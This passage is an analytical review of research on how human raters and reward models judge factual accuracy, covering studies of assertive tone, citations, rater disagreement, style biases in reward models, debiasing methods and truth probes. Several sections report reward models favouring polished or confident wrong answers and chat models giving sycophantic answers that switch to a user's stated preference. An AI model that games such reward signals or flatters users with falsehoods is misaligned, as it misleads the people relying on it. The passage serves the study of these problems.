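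Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the normal tone, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Lack of access to sources can't fully explain this, because assertiveness also hid cases where an answer misrepresented information in the prompt, which raters could have caught by rereading it. A confident tone seems to make people less inclined to check even what is in front of them. If so, it also undermines a rule that tells raters to search when unsure, since confident answers are the least likely to leave them unsure.

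Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues caution that good answers may simply seem more assertive to people. The researchers' own annotations are also not a neutral standard, and changing a model's tone also changes what it writes. Still, the reversal for cautious answers is hard to explain if raters track the facts, and it is just what we would expect if they reward plausibility.

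### Citations that support nothing

Citations can help raters check claims, but they also make an answer look well researched to raters who never open them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Members of the public asked their own questions, saw two anonymous answers and voted for the one they preferred.

For about 800 conversations, a language model labelled each cited page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the attached claim. Miroyan and colleagues added the counts to a Bradley-Terry regression. The coefficients were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so one more unit of either on the study's normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to 57%. The effect of contradicting citations was not significant, but the sample was fairly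 small, so this doesn't prove that voters ignored them.

These are correlations, and answers with many citations may appeal to voters for other reasons. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false. The irrelevant pages were often on a related topic, or the claim differed subtly from the page's content, so voters would have had to read closely to notice. But training a reward model on these votes would push it to favor irrelevant links almost as strongly as relevant ones. Miroyan and colleagues warn that votes may diverge from factual accuracy.

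In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues analysed comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by raters who had access to the cited sources. In one dataset, ResearchQA, the raters held or were studying for PhDs. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatched citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points.

However, "mismatch" here means that a citation in the text has no entry in the reference list, or that an entry in the list is never cited. A rater can spot this without opening any sources. The penalty shows that raters read the answers with some care, but it doesn't show whether they noticed sources that failed to support a claim. If anything, it is evidence for coherence, because the fault is an inconsistency between two parts of the answer. The result also comes from only 169 comparisons between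 the same two language models.

The studies also differ on the number of citations. Voters in Search Arena preferred more, while Hou and colleagues found that raters preferred fewer, both in ResearchQA and in SciArena, a much larger dataset with 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. Different definitions may explain part of this conflict. Hou and colleagues measured the total number of citations separately from their diversity, meaning how evenly an answer draws on different sources, and raters in both datasets liked diversity. A rater who likes many sources but dislikes repeated citations of the same one would fit both studies.

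The raters and questions also differed. A researcher comparing two literature summaries has more background knowledge than most members of the public, and probably more patience with references. This probably affects how often raters miss unsupported claims, but neither study measured that for experts.

Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs to four language models, which could not open the sources. The models did not penalize mismatches as strongly as human raters did. Their judgments did change when the researchers scrambled the titles in a reference list or made the publication years wrong. Random wrong years in the past lowered their preference for an answer more than years in the future did, even though future years are obviously impossible. Developers who replace human comparisons with AI ones may therefore lose one of the few checks on citations that human raters have been shown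 to make.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters disagree mostly about things other than facts. This makes disagreement less useful to developers for finding answers that need checking. In two datasets where several people had judged each pair of answers, raters were split on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, before filtering for agreement.

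The researchers sorted samples of these disputes by cause, allowing more than one cause per dispute. Length and level of detail contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors, including invented facts and broken outputs, to 14% and 24%. In one dispute involving an error, a user asked about an algorithm from number theory, and an answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater would need some mathematics to see that this doesn't solve the problem.

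These percentages don't measure how often raters miss errors. Raters may disagree when only one of them spots a mistake, but when nobody spots it, they can agree completely, and the false answer enters the training data with a label that looks reliable.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how reward models score disputed pairs. A model trained on combined ratings from HelpSteer2 scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters had agreed on the better one, and still 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in both directions. Training on each rater's label separately made the models less decisive in general, but they still failed to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

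Combining labels before training can make a split look more decisive than it was. In the Great Wall example, 44% of raters chose the true answer, and it scored 0.24 below the false one. If developers instead use the majority verdict of every three raters, the true answer wins only 41% of the verdicts, and its deficit grows to 0.36. With five raters per verdict, the deficit grows to 0.45. The same effect would favour the true answer if most raters recognised it.

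Some votes may not express a preference. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers that people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent raters judged content more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100, so the inconsistency was not just random noise around a shared opinion.

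These are again judgements of harm, not fact. Ghafouri and colleagues also think that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. For factual questions, the nearest equivalent of a non-attitude is a guess. A rater who has to choose between two answers with no idea which is true will go by something else, and Hosking's results suggest that tone is a strong candidate. HelpSteer2 at least gives such raters an "unsure" box.

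### Hurried raters and raters with sources

The evidence suggests that raters who work quickly and without sources reward plausibility. They trust confident answers too much and cautious ones too little, and voters on a public website reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Coherence has some influence, because raters can see a contradiction or a missing reference on the page, but their general impression of an answer can distort even that judgement. I see no sign that these raters apply consensus as a separate standard, although many of them will share the same popular beliefs.

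ResearchQA and SciArena raters, and to a lesser degree the trained raters of HelpSteer2, come closer to rewarding correspondence with the facts. Their task requires this, and they can consult something other than the answer. How close they come is uncertain, because the favourable evidence consists of instructions, ratings by the same people and a penalty for faulty reference lists. A proper test would give such raters pairs of equally polished answers, one true and one false, let them search, and record their choices and how long they took.

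Raters may not need to check facts very often. Suppose that the Search Arena coefficient for irrelevant citations is causal and that none of those voters checked anything. A false answer with one extra unit of irrelevant citations would then win 56.7% of the votes against an otherwise equal true one. By the threshold from the previous section, only about 12% of raters would have to check the facts to cancel that advantage. But a false answer can also be longer and more assertive than its rival, and each of these advantages means more raters would have to check.

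Expertise without checking is a weaker safeguard. A specialist will recognise many errors from memory, but a long technical answer can contain dozens of claims, some outside the specialist's field. When the specialist neither knows a claim nor looks it up, the label still depends on how convincing the answer seems.

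## How reward scores change when an answer is made false, incoherent or more polished

Researchers can look for the standard behind a reward model's scores without observing any raters. They change one feature of an answer, keep everything else as close to the original as they can, and compare the two scores.

Reward models use different scales, so most studies report how often one version of an answer outscores the other, not by how many points. Changing only one feature of an answer is hard, because a longer answer usually says more, and a language model that adds jargon may also improve the grammar.

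This evidence is limited mainly because leading laboratories don't publish the reward models they use to train their chatbots, so nearly all the results concern open models. Many of these have about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Several of the studies below also use reward models trained on the same public dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference, which has about 77,000 comparisons. A bias that these models share may therefore come from the dataset and not be common to reward models in general.

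### False answers usually score lower

An ordinary reward model gives a meaningful score only at the end of an answer. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained models whose output after each word or word fragment estimates the score of the finished answer. Plotting these estimates shows where in the answer the estimated score rises or falls.

One set of curves shows the reward scores for answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" got the highest final score. With "It is Rome", the score dipped at first, then rose sharply when the name appeared. With "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", the score fell, then partly recovered once the nickname was complete. The score also fell with "Rome, also known as The City of Love" and with "Rome, GA", a city in the American state of Georgia.

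The two nicknames have the same structure and almost the same length, and only one is right, so they are a well-matched pair. But nicknames are poorly suited to telling correspondence from consensus, because Rome is the Eternal City only in the sense that people call it that. Another of Nikulkov's examples avoids this problem. In a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the reward curve drops sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers over the correct ones that follow. Nikulkov chose these examples as illustrations, so they show that a reward model can penalise a specific error, but not how often it does.

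In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how often reward models give an accurate answer a higher score than inaccurate ones. The factuality part of the benchmark has 475 questions from chatbot users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Some inaccurate answers contain ordinary mistakes by language models, and others contain subtle errors that the researchers told a model to insert. One false answer about cricket describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes.

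In the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best conventional reward model overall on the benchmark, gave the accurate answer the top score on 84.6% of the factual questions. Claude Opus 4 did so on 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 75.5%, but these are chatbots prompted to act as judges, not the reward models used to train them. Reward models were worse at detecting natural mistakes than planted ones. More than half of the questions use planted mistakes, so the scores probably overstate how well the models detect natural ones.

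Nikulkov's 2026 results on the same questions vary much more. The table compares Nikulkov's baselines, which are ordinary reward models trained on the Skywork data.

| Base model | Accuracy on held-out preference pairs | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 72.6% |

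The columns aren't directly comparable, because the first is for choosing between two answers and the second is for choosing among four. If the scores followed the Bradley-Terry formula, 40.2% among four answers would correspond to about 67% between two. The two 8B models predict preferences almost equally well, but one identifies the accurate answer far more often. So a network that is poor at spotting errors can evidently fit preference data nearly as well as one that is fairly good at it. Accuracy also rises with size in the Qwen3 family, so results from small open models may understate what a large private one can do.

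RewardBench 2's labels also have a weakness, because they depend on two language models. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of questions on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest. If both models share a misconception, the benchmark labels it as accurate. The discarded questions probably include many of the hardest. The benchmark is therefore least reliable for the cases that would separate correspondence from consensus, and a high score partly measures agreement with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

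Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Skywork data and on a dataset made for the Tülu 3 assistant. The Tülu data gave better results on factuality, 75.4% against 62.5% for a Llama 3.1 8B model. The Tülu dataset consists of GPT-4o's preferences, and GPT-4o also helped to mark the factuality test, so some of the 13-point advantage may come from learning those preferences.

A cleaner test uses questions with answer keys. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, which test reward models separately on human preference and correctness. The preference part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous chatbots. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, and takes its labels from existing tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics,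 programming and instruction-following.

Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their reward models on both parts. Scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.93, which suggests that a reward model good at one is good at the other. However, three of the 17, including models trained on deliberately reversed preferences, were much weaker than the rest. Without these three, the correlation falls to about 0.63. One of the three scored 62.2% on human preference, matching the average of the other 14, but scored 54.5% on correctness, three points below the worst of them. The best of the 17 reached only 64.6% on correctness.

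### Mathematical solutions with the question removed

Coherence is hard to test by itself, because an edit that breaks an answer's logic usually makes the answer false too. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They collected 32 solutions to each math problem and altered the text they gave to mathematical reward models. In some runs they removed the question, swapped it for a different one, or changed its numbers. In others they kept the question and cut the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

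Removing the question changed the scores least. Replacing it with another changed them moderately, and altering its numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Cutting solution steps also had a large effect, particularly when only the final answer remained. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models' scores depend on whether a solution is coherent and much less on whether it solves the problem.

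They then tested whether the altered inputs led to worse choices. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks one. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four test sets, for a strong solver (Qwen2.5-Math 7B, N = 16) and a weak one (Llama 3.2 1B, N = 8).

| What the reward model saw | Strong solver | Weak solver |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
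| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

The strong solver leaves little room for improvement, so its column is not very informative. With the weak solver, selection adds 10.4 points, and removing the question reduces that gain by 3.0 points, or nearly a third, so the question matters more than the paper's title suggests. The remaining gain is also less surprising than it seems, because solutions usually restate the numbers in the problem, and a person could check much of the arithmetic without seeing the question.

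Pairing a solution with the wrong question removes the benefit entirely. A reward model that judged only a solution's internal coherence would do equally well with any question, so these models must also respond to how well the solution fits the question. Correspondence predicts this too, because a correct solution to one problem is normally a wrong answer to another. It also predicts the effect of altering the numbers, which turns a right answer into a wrong one. The best evidence for coherence is that the models can still rank solutions fairly well when they have nothing to compare them with.

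Developers trained these reward models on labels that mark mathematical solutions as right or wrong, not on raters' comparisons of two answers like the other models in this section. Coherence is also a better guide to truth in mathematics than in any other subject, since a solution is correct if every step follows from the problem. A reward model that had learned to score coherent solutions highly there would also give a high score to the elaborate false answer about the Great Wall. The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that even labels that track correctness closely can produce a network whose scores depend on a sign of correctness rather than on correctness itself. The same seems likely for networks trained on preference labels, which track correctness less closely, but the experiment doesn't test this.

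### Confidence, jargon and vagueness

Researchers can easily change an answer's stated confidence without changing the rest of the answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse answers from the original RewardBench and appended a line giving a confidence score out of 10, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They also added an instruction to each prompt asking for a score, so the line wasn't out of place.

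When two copies of an answer differed only in the number stating their confidence, reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher. This held both for answers the benchmark labeled better and for those it labeled worse. When the better answer had a low number and the worse answer a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than without the numbers.

High confidence is arguably a merit in a right answer, but it is a fault in a wrong one, and a reward model that tracked the facts would penalise it there. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so raters probably didn't directly teach the models to reward high ones. The models may have generalised from the assertive tone that raters favoured in Hosking's experiments.

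Further training changed this behaviour. Leng and colleagues trained a reward model to score chosen answers higher when they came with high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they came with low confidence. Afterwards it scored rejected answers higher when their confidence was low, and it ranked answers without confidence scores about as well as before. But this method ties confidence to raters' choices, so if raters chose a convincing falsehood, the model was trained to favour high confidence in it.

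*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on the same edited answers. It studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user (covered in a later section). A language model rewrote each answer to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. The paper compared these two rewrites with each other, so any unrelated changes the rewriting model introduced should appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted as the human judgment.

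The four reward models in the study, all trained on the Skywork data, preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, so the models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. One jargon-filled answer replaces a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure with one that uses "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The vague answers were mostly to research questions about language technology, where a reader needs specifics.

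These results complicate the idea that reward models score answers by how plausible they seem to readers. A model that gives higher scores to jargon its readers dislike has learned features that accompanied approval in its training data, and it keeps rewarding them even when they no longer win readers' approval.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. They argue that reward models amplify small imbalances like this one, but some of the amplification comes from how they count. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a lead of only about 0.18 points. If two answers are otherwise identical, a reward model that always added 0.18 points for jargon would prefer the answer with jargon in 100% of pairs. A lopsided preference between matched answers therefore shows that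 the bonus is consistent, but not how large it is. To find out whether it is large enough to matter, researchers have to test it against another difference between the answers, such as an error.

### Correct answers against polished ones

RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, varies the length and formatting of correct and incorrect answers. Each prompt has one of each, written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes them in full. In the "easy" split the correct answer has the richer style, in the "normal" split the styles match, and in the "hard" split the incorrect answer has the richer style.

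*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six open reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models scored the correct answer higher in 88% of easy comparisons, 74% of normal ones and 46% of hard ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results on the hard comparisons ranged from 34%, for the Tülu project's reward model, to 54%.

Some of the preference for richer style may be reasonable, because the short versions leave out detail that a reader might want. The benchmark counts a failure whenever a reward model scores a detailed wrong answer above a short correct one. That is the right way to test whether scores depend on truth, but it doesn't mean that everything the model rewards in the longer answer is superficial.

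### Attempts to remove the biases

Sun and colleagues tried to make the same six models ignore formatting without retraining them. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one with Markdown and one without, and used these to find ten internal features that respond to the markup. They then set those features to zero while the model scored an answer. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 points in the hard split and fell by 5.1 in the easy split, which narrowed the gap from about 42 points to 30. The method targets only markup, so much of the remaining gap may come from length.

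The same approach worked on politeness in a small test. Adding a few polite phrases to the incorrect answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the matching features raised it to 66.0%. But the approach can overcorrect. When Sun and colleagues took formatting features from one reward model and suppressed them in the Tülu model, accuracy rose from 34% to 62% in the hard split, where the wrong answer is the more polished one, but fell from 92% to 54% in the easy split. The Tülu model now did better on the hard split than on the easy one, and its overall accuracy fell.

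Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed the training data instead. They estimated how each of 74,508 Skywork comparisons affected a reward model's performance on the three RM-Bench splits. They then gave more weight to comparisons that reduced the model's reliance on style and less to those that increased it, reversed about 5% of the labels, and retrained the model. For a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard split but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy split.

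The new weights lowered accuracy on questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, from 96% to 52% in the easy split. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small group of training comparisons in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. When a reward model no longer favors length, a full answer is less likely to outscore a refusal. A second version, with separate targets for each subject, raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3. A drawback of both versions is that the researchers used RM-Bench to set the targets as well as to measure success.

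Bharadwaj and colleagues earlier added training pairs in which the rejected answer shows the unwanted feature. This reduced the models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models' preference for lists already roughly matched people's and the extra training reduced that preference too much.

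Reward models can also be trained to write out their reasons. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that reads two answers together, lists their differences, and marks each as material or immaterial before choosing. Length and formatting normally count as immaterial. During training, the model earned a reward only if it chose the right answer and the differences it listed matched reference evidence. The 8B version scored 76.1% overall on RM-Bench, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o as a judge and at most 67.7% for the conventional reward models tested. Methods that suppress style, by contrast, hardly changed overall accuracy. By subject, the 8B version scored 73.1% in chat, 75.9% in mathematics and 63.2% in code. JudgeLRM, another model that reasons before judging, scored 86.4% in mathematics.

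### How much polish offsets an error

The normal split shows how a falsehood affects the score when style is matched. The 74% average for the six Llama models overstates how well they penalize falsehoods, though, because RM-Bench includes safety questions, where the correct answer may be a refusal and reward models do very well. The table leaves out the safety questions and gives Wang and colleagues' results for the Gemma 2 9B reward model before they reweighted its training data.

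| Subject | Correct answer more polished | Styles matched | Incorrect answer more polished | Effect of correctness | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The last two columns roughly estimate the effects of correctness and polish on one scale. The calculation assumes that the correct answer's lead in reward score follows a logistic distribution across pairs, and that correctness and polish each shift that distribution by a fixed amount. The effect of correctness is then the log-odds of the accuracy with matched styles, and the effect of polish is half the difference between the log-odds of the accuracy in the easy and hard splits. Both effects are measured relative to the spread of the leads within each subject, not in raw reward points, so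 only comparisons within a row mean much.

Polish affects the score about one and a half times as much as correctness in chat, about four times as much in mathematics, and about ten times as much in code, where the reward model's scores barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When style is matched, making an answer false lowers its score on average, but adding detail or improving the formatting usually raises it by more than that. The Great Wall example produced the same pattern when 30% of the invented raters checked the facts.

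A policy loses a lot of reward for an error that an informed reader would notice at once, but it may lose almost none for an error hidden in a calculation. The best reward models on RewardBench 2 pick out the accurate answer more than four times in five when the errors are ones that two chatbots could recognise. Finding a mistake in mathematics or code often requires working through the problem, and a conventional reward model gives its score without writing any working. This is probably why models that reason before scoring do so much better in mathematics.

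Reducing the effect of polish did little to increase the effect of correctness. On pairs with matched styles, average accuracy fell by about 1.0 point with Sun and colleagues' method and by 1.5 points with the first version of Wang and colleagues' reweighting, but rose by 0.6 points with the second version. In chat, the first version almost completely removed the advantage of polish. Accuracy was 65.5% when the correct answer had the richer style and 65.9% when the incorrect one did. With matched styles it was 74.3%, about one point higher than before reweighting, so the incorrect answer still outscored the correct one in roughly a quarter of those pairs.

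## What reward models represent internally and inherit from pretraining

A reward model may score a polished wrong answer above a plain right one because its network contains no usable information about the error, or because that information affects the score less than polish does. The first problem calls for a stronger network or an outside check, while better training comparisons might solve the second. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from scores alone, so some examine the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when scoring a text.

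### What a probe can and cannot show

To train a probe for truth, a researcher runs true and false statements through a network and records its activations at one layer. The probe is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the network unchanged. Researchers call these weights a direction because they define a line through the space of possible activations. If the probe can also tell true from false in new statements, the activations differ systematically between true and false statements.

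The score may still ignore that difference. As Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, explains, an ordinary reward model computes its score from its final activations $h$ with a weighted sum of its own:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Suppose a reward model had only two final activations. The first is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, and the second is 1 if the answer has references and 0 if it has none. The score depends only on references if the model's weights are 0 and 2, and only on truth if they are 2 and 0. A truth probe would be perfectly accurate in both cases, because it uses its own weights and not the reward model's. A real reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 final activations, which can carry a lot of information that never affects the score.

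Probes can also pick up the wrong property. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) measured how a language model's activations changed when they added the correct answer to questions from a science test. The average change was very consistent from question to question, but it mostly reflected that an answer had been added. Gemma 2 2B got 27.6% right when they used this change to choose among candidate answers, and 66.5% when they instead used the difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers.

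### Contrast-consistent search

A probe normally needs labels, and labels bring in the opinions of whoever wrote them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to find a truth direction without labels by using a fact about logic: a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Macijauskas (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, sets out the method. Each question appears once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

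$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises the probe for hedging, since otherwise it could satisfy the first term by answering 0.5 every time.

On the question of whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a probe that gives "yes" 0.1 and "no" 0.9 has a loss of 0.01. One that gives both answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives both 0.9 has a loss of 1.45. But a probe that gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 also has a loss of 0.01. The loss doesn't show which end of the probe's direction means true, so researchers normally use some labels to decide.

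A worse difficulty is that truth isn't the only property that exactly one of the two answers has. If most people would say yes, then "yes" is the popular answer and "no" isn't, so a probe for popularity satisfies the formula just as well. So does a probe for what a particular speaker believes. Macijauskas notes that later researchers found other features that pass the test, so the original hope that few besides truth would pass has not held up. Coherence between a statement and its negation is a fair requirement for any account of truth, so it can't be used to choose among them.

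CCS is also much more accurate on some datasets than others. Macijauskas replicated CCS on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. On a dataset where the task is to identify the topic of an encyclopedia entry, CCS was 98.4% accurate, compared with 99.0% for a probe trained with labels. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, CCS was 55.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for the probe trained with labels.

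### A reward model made from a truth probe

Macijauskas built new reward models out of truth probes. Despite his dissertation's title, he did not probe reward models that had learned from human preferences. His reward model puts the policy's answer into a template that asks whether the text is truthful, runs the template through a newer version of UnifiedQA with "yes" and then with "no", and uses the probe's output as the reward. The score therefore has to depend on whatever the probe measures, whereas a probe of an ordinary reward model could find information that doesn't affect the score.

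Probes trained with labels performed much better than those trained without them. Macijauskas measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On QNLI, with the 3-billion-parameter model he used for policy training, a probe trained with labels scored 0.940, while VINC, a faster relative of CCS that uses no labels, scored 0.536. Rewards from probes trained without labels improved the policy little or not at all.

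With the labelled probe as the reward, one version of the Vicuna chatbot improved from 58.3% to 81.2% on QNLI, and another from 69.0% to 87.0%. Training used at most 8,192 examples. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by about 1.5 points for both, a small but encouraging gain.

The task was very narrow, though, because the policy only had to answer yes or no. When it wrote anything else, the probe's rewards were close to arbitrary and often high, so Macijauskas had to assign those answers a reward of –1 by hand. Every training run still broke down before finishing one pass through the data. "Truthful" here also meant agreeing with a dataset's answer key. The experiment shows that a truth probe can serve as a reward where someone has already labelled similar questions, but a chatbot's answers cover far more than such questions.

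### Probes on reward models trained on preferences

Researchers have done very little of this work on ordinary reward models. Nadaf describes studies of the models' internal mechanisms as "almost non-existent". Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a truth probe in *Probing Preference Representations*, where they trained classifiers on the final activations of open reward models to predict six properties of an answer, including correctness and coherence.

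Reward models usually did better than the chat models in the comparison. For Llama 3 8B, the chat model reached 61.8% on correctness and 62.8% on coherence, while the reward model FsfairX reached 69.8% and 68.8%. At first sight, preference training seems to have made information about correctness and coherence easier to extract, by roughly similar amounts.

RM-Mistral-7B and RM-Gemma-2B come from different base models, yet both scored 74.5% on correctness and 90.9% on complexity, and they were within 0.1 points of each other on coherence. We would expect this if both classifiers gave nearly every answer the more common label. In that case, calling every answer correct would score about 74.5%, and no reward model in the main results did better. In a harder version with three labels, the same two models fell to 28.2% and 27.2% on correctness, below the 33% expected from random guessing. FsfairX's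 lead over the chat model could therefore reflect more information about correctness or just a classifier that guesses "correct" more often. The comparison is also harder to interpret because Huo and colleagues say in one place that the chat models had preference training too.

Another problem is that the labels come from HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2, and record what raters thought was correct. A probe that predicted them perfectly might be detecting truth or whatever made an answer look correct to a rater. Huo and colleagues found that reward models with higher probe accuracy produced better policies, with correlations above 0.8 for each property. But they varied the amount of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and more data could improve probe accuracy and the policies separately.

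Nadaf used two methods to study how Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B reward model forms its score. The first method multiplies each component's output by the model's final weights to calculate how much that component adds to the score. On 200 pairs of answers that tested correctness, the last layers appeared to contribute most, as they did for helpfulness and safety. The second method swaps a component's activations between the better and worse answers and measures how far the score moves. On the one correctness pair tested this way, layers in the first half of the network had the biggest effects. The two methods' rankings of components had a correlation of –0.26.

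A single pair isn't enough to locate where a reward model processes correctness, but it shows that inferring what a score depends on from a calculation that changes nothing in the model could be misleading. The correctness pairs had the smallest average score gap in this model, at 4.5 points compared with 6.4 for helpfulness and 9.4 for safety. That fits the weak effect of correctness in the scoring tests, although the correctness pairs may just have been closer in quality.

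### What is true and what the user expects

Language models have received much more attention from researchers who train probes, and these results matter here because developers build reward models from language models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
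- empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level)
- logical (what follows from given premises)
- fictional (Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor)
- ethical (behaviour that people generally recognise as right)

A probe trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the others. This is a problem for a simple correspondence reading, because Frodo and Mordor don't exist, so no real event makes a statement about them true. The probes detect something broader than fit with the physical world. It might be closer to what a well-informed writer would say, which is hard to separate from consensus among people who know the subject.

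The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an invented biography in which an expert user stated a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The labels therefore show whether the answer changed, not whether it was false, and an expert's opinion is a good reason to change some answers. A probe that correctly detects literal truth could still score poorly on this test.

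Another of their tests separates truth from expectation more cleanly. It puts ordinary true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label the false statements as honest and the true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that followed literal truth should score near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations should score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they didn't follow either consistently.

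The missing information was still in the network, since a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. But when the researchers pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along a general truth direction of this kind, the model became slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on a test of factual questions. Pushing along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made it slightly better. The model doesn't seem to rely on the general direction when it answers, even though that direction predicts truth across many settings.

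Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, seems to separate sycophancy further from other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic answers. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

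An earlier result seems to point the other way. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that truth directions largely survive post-training. They trained probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to the chat version. On six sets of simple statements, such as which country a city is in, these probes came within four points of probes trained on the chat version, and did better on three. Pushing the chat model's activations along the base model's truth direction also switched its verdicts between true and false about as effectively as using its own direction.

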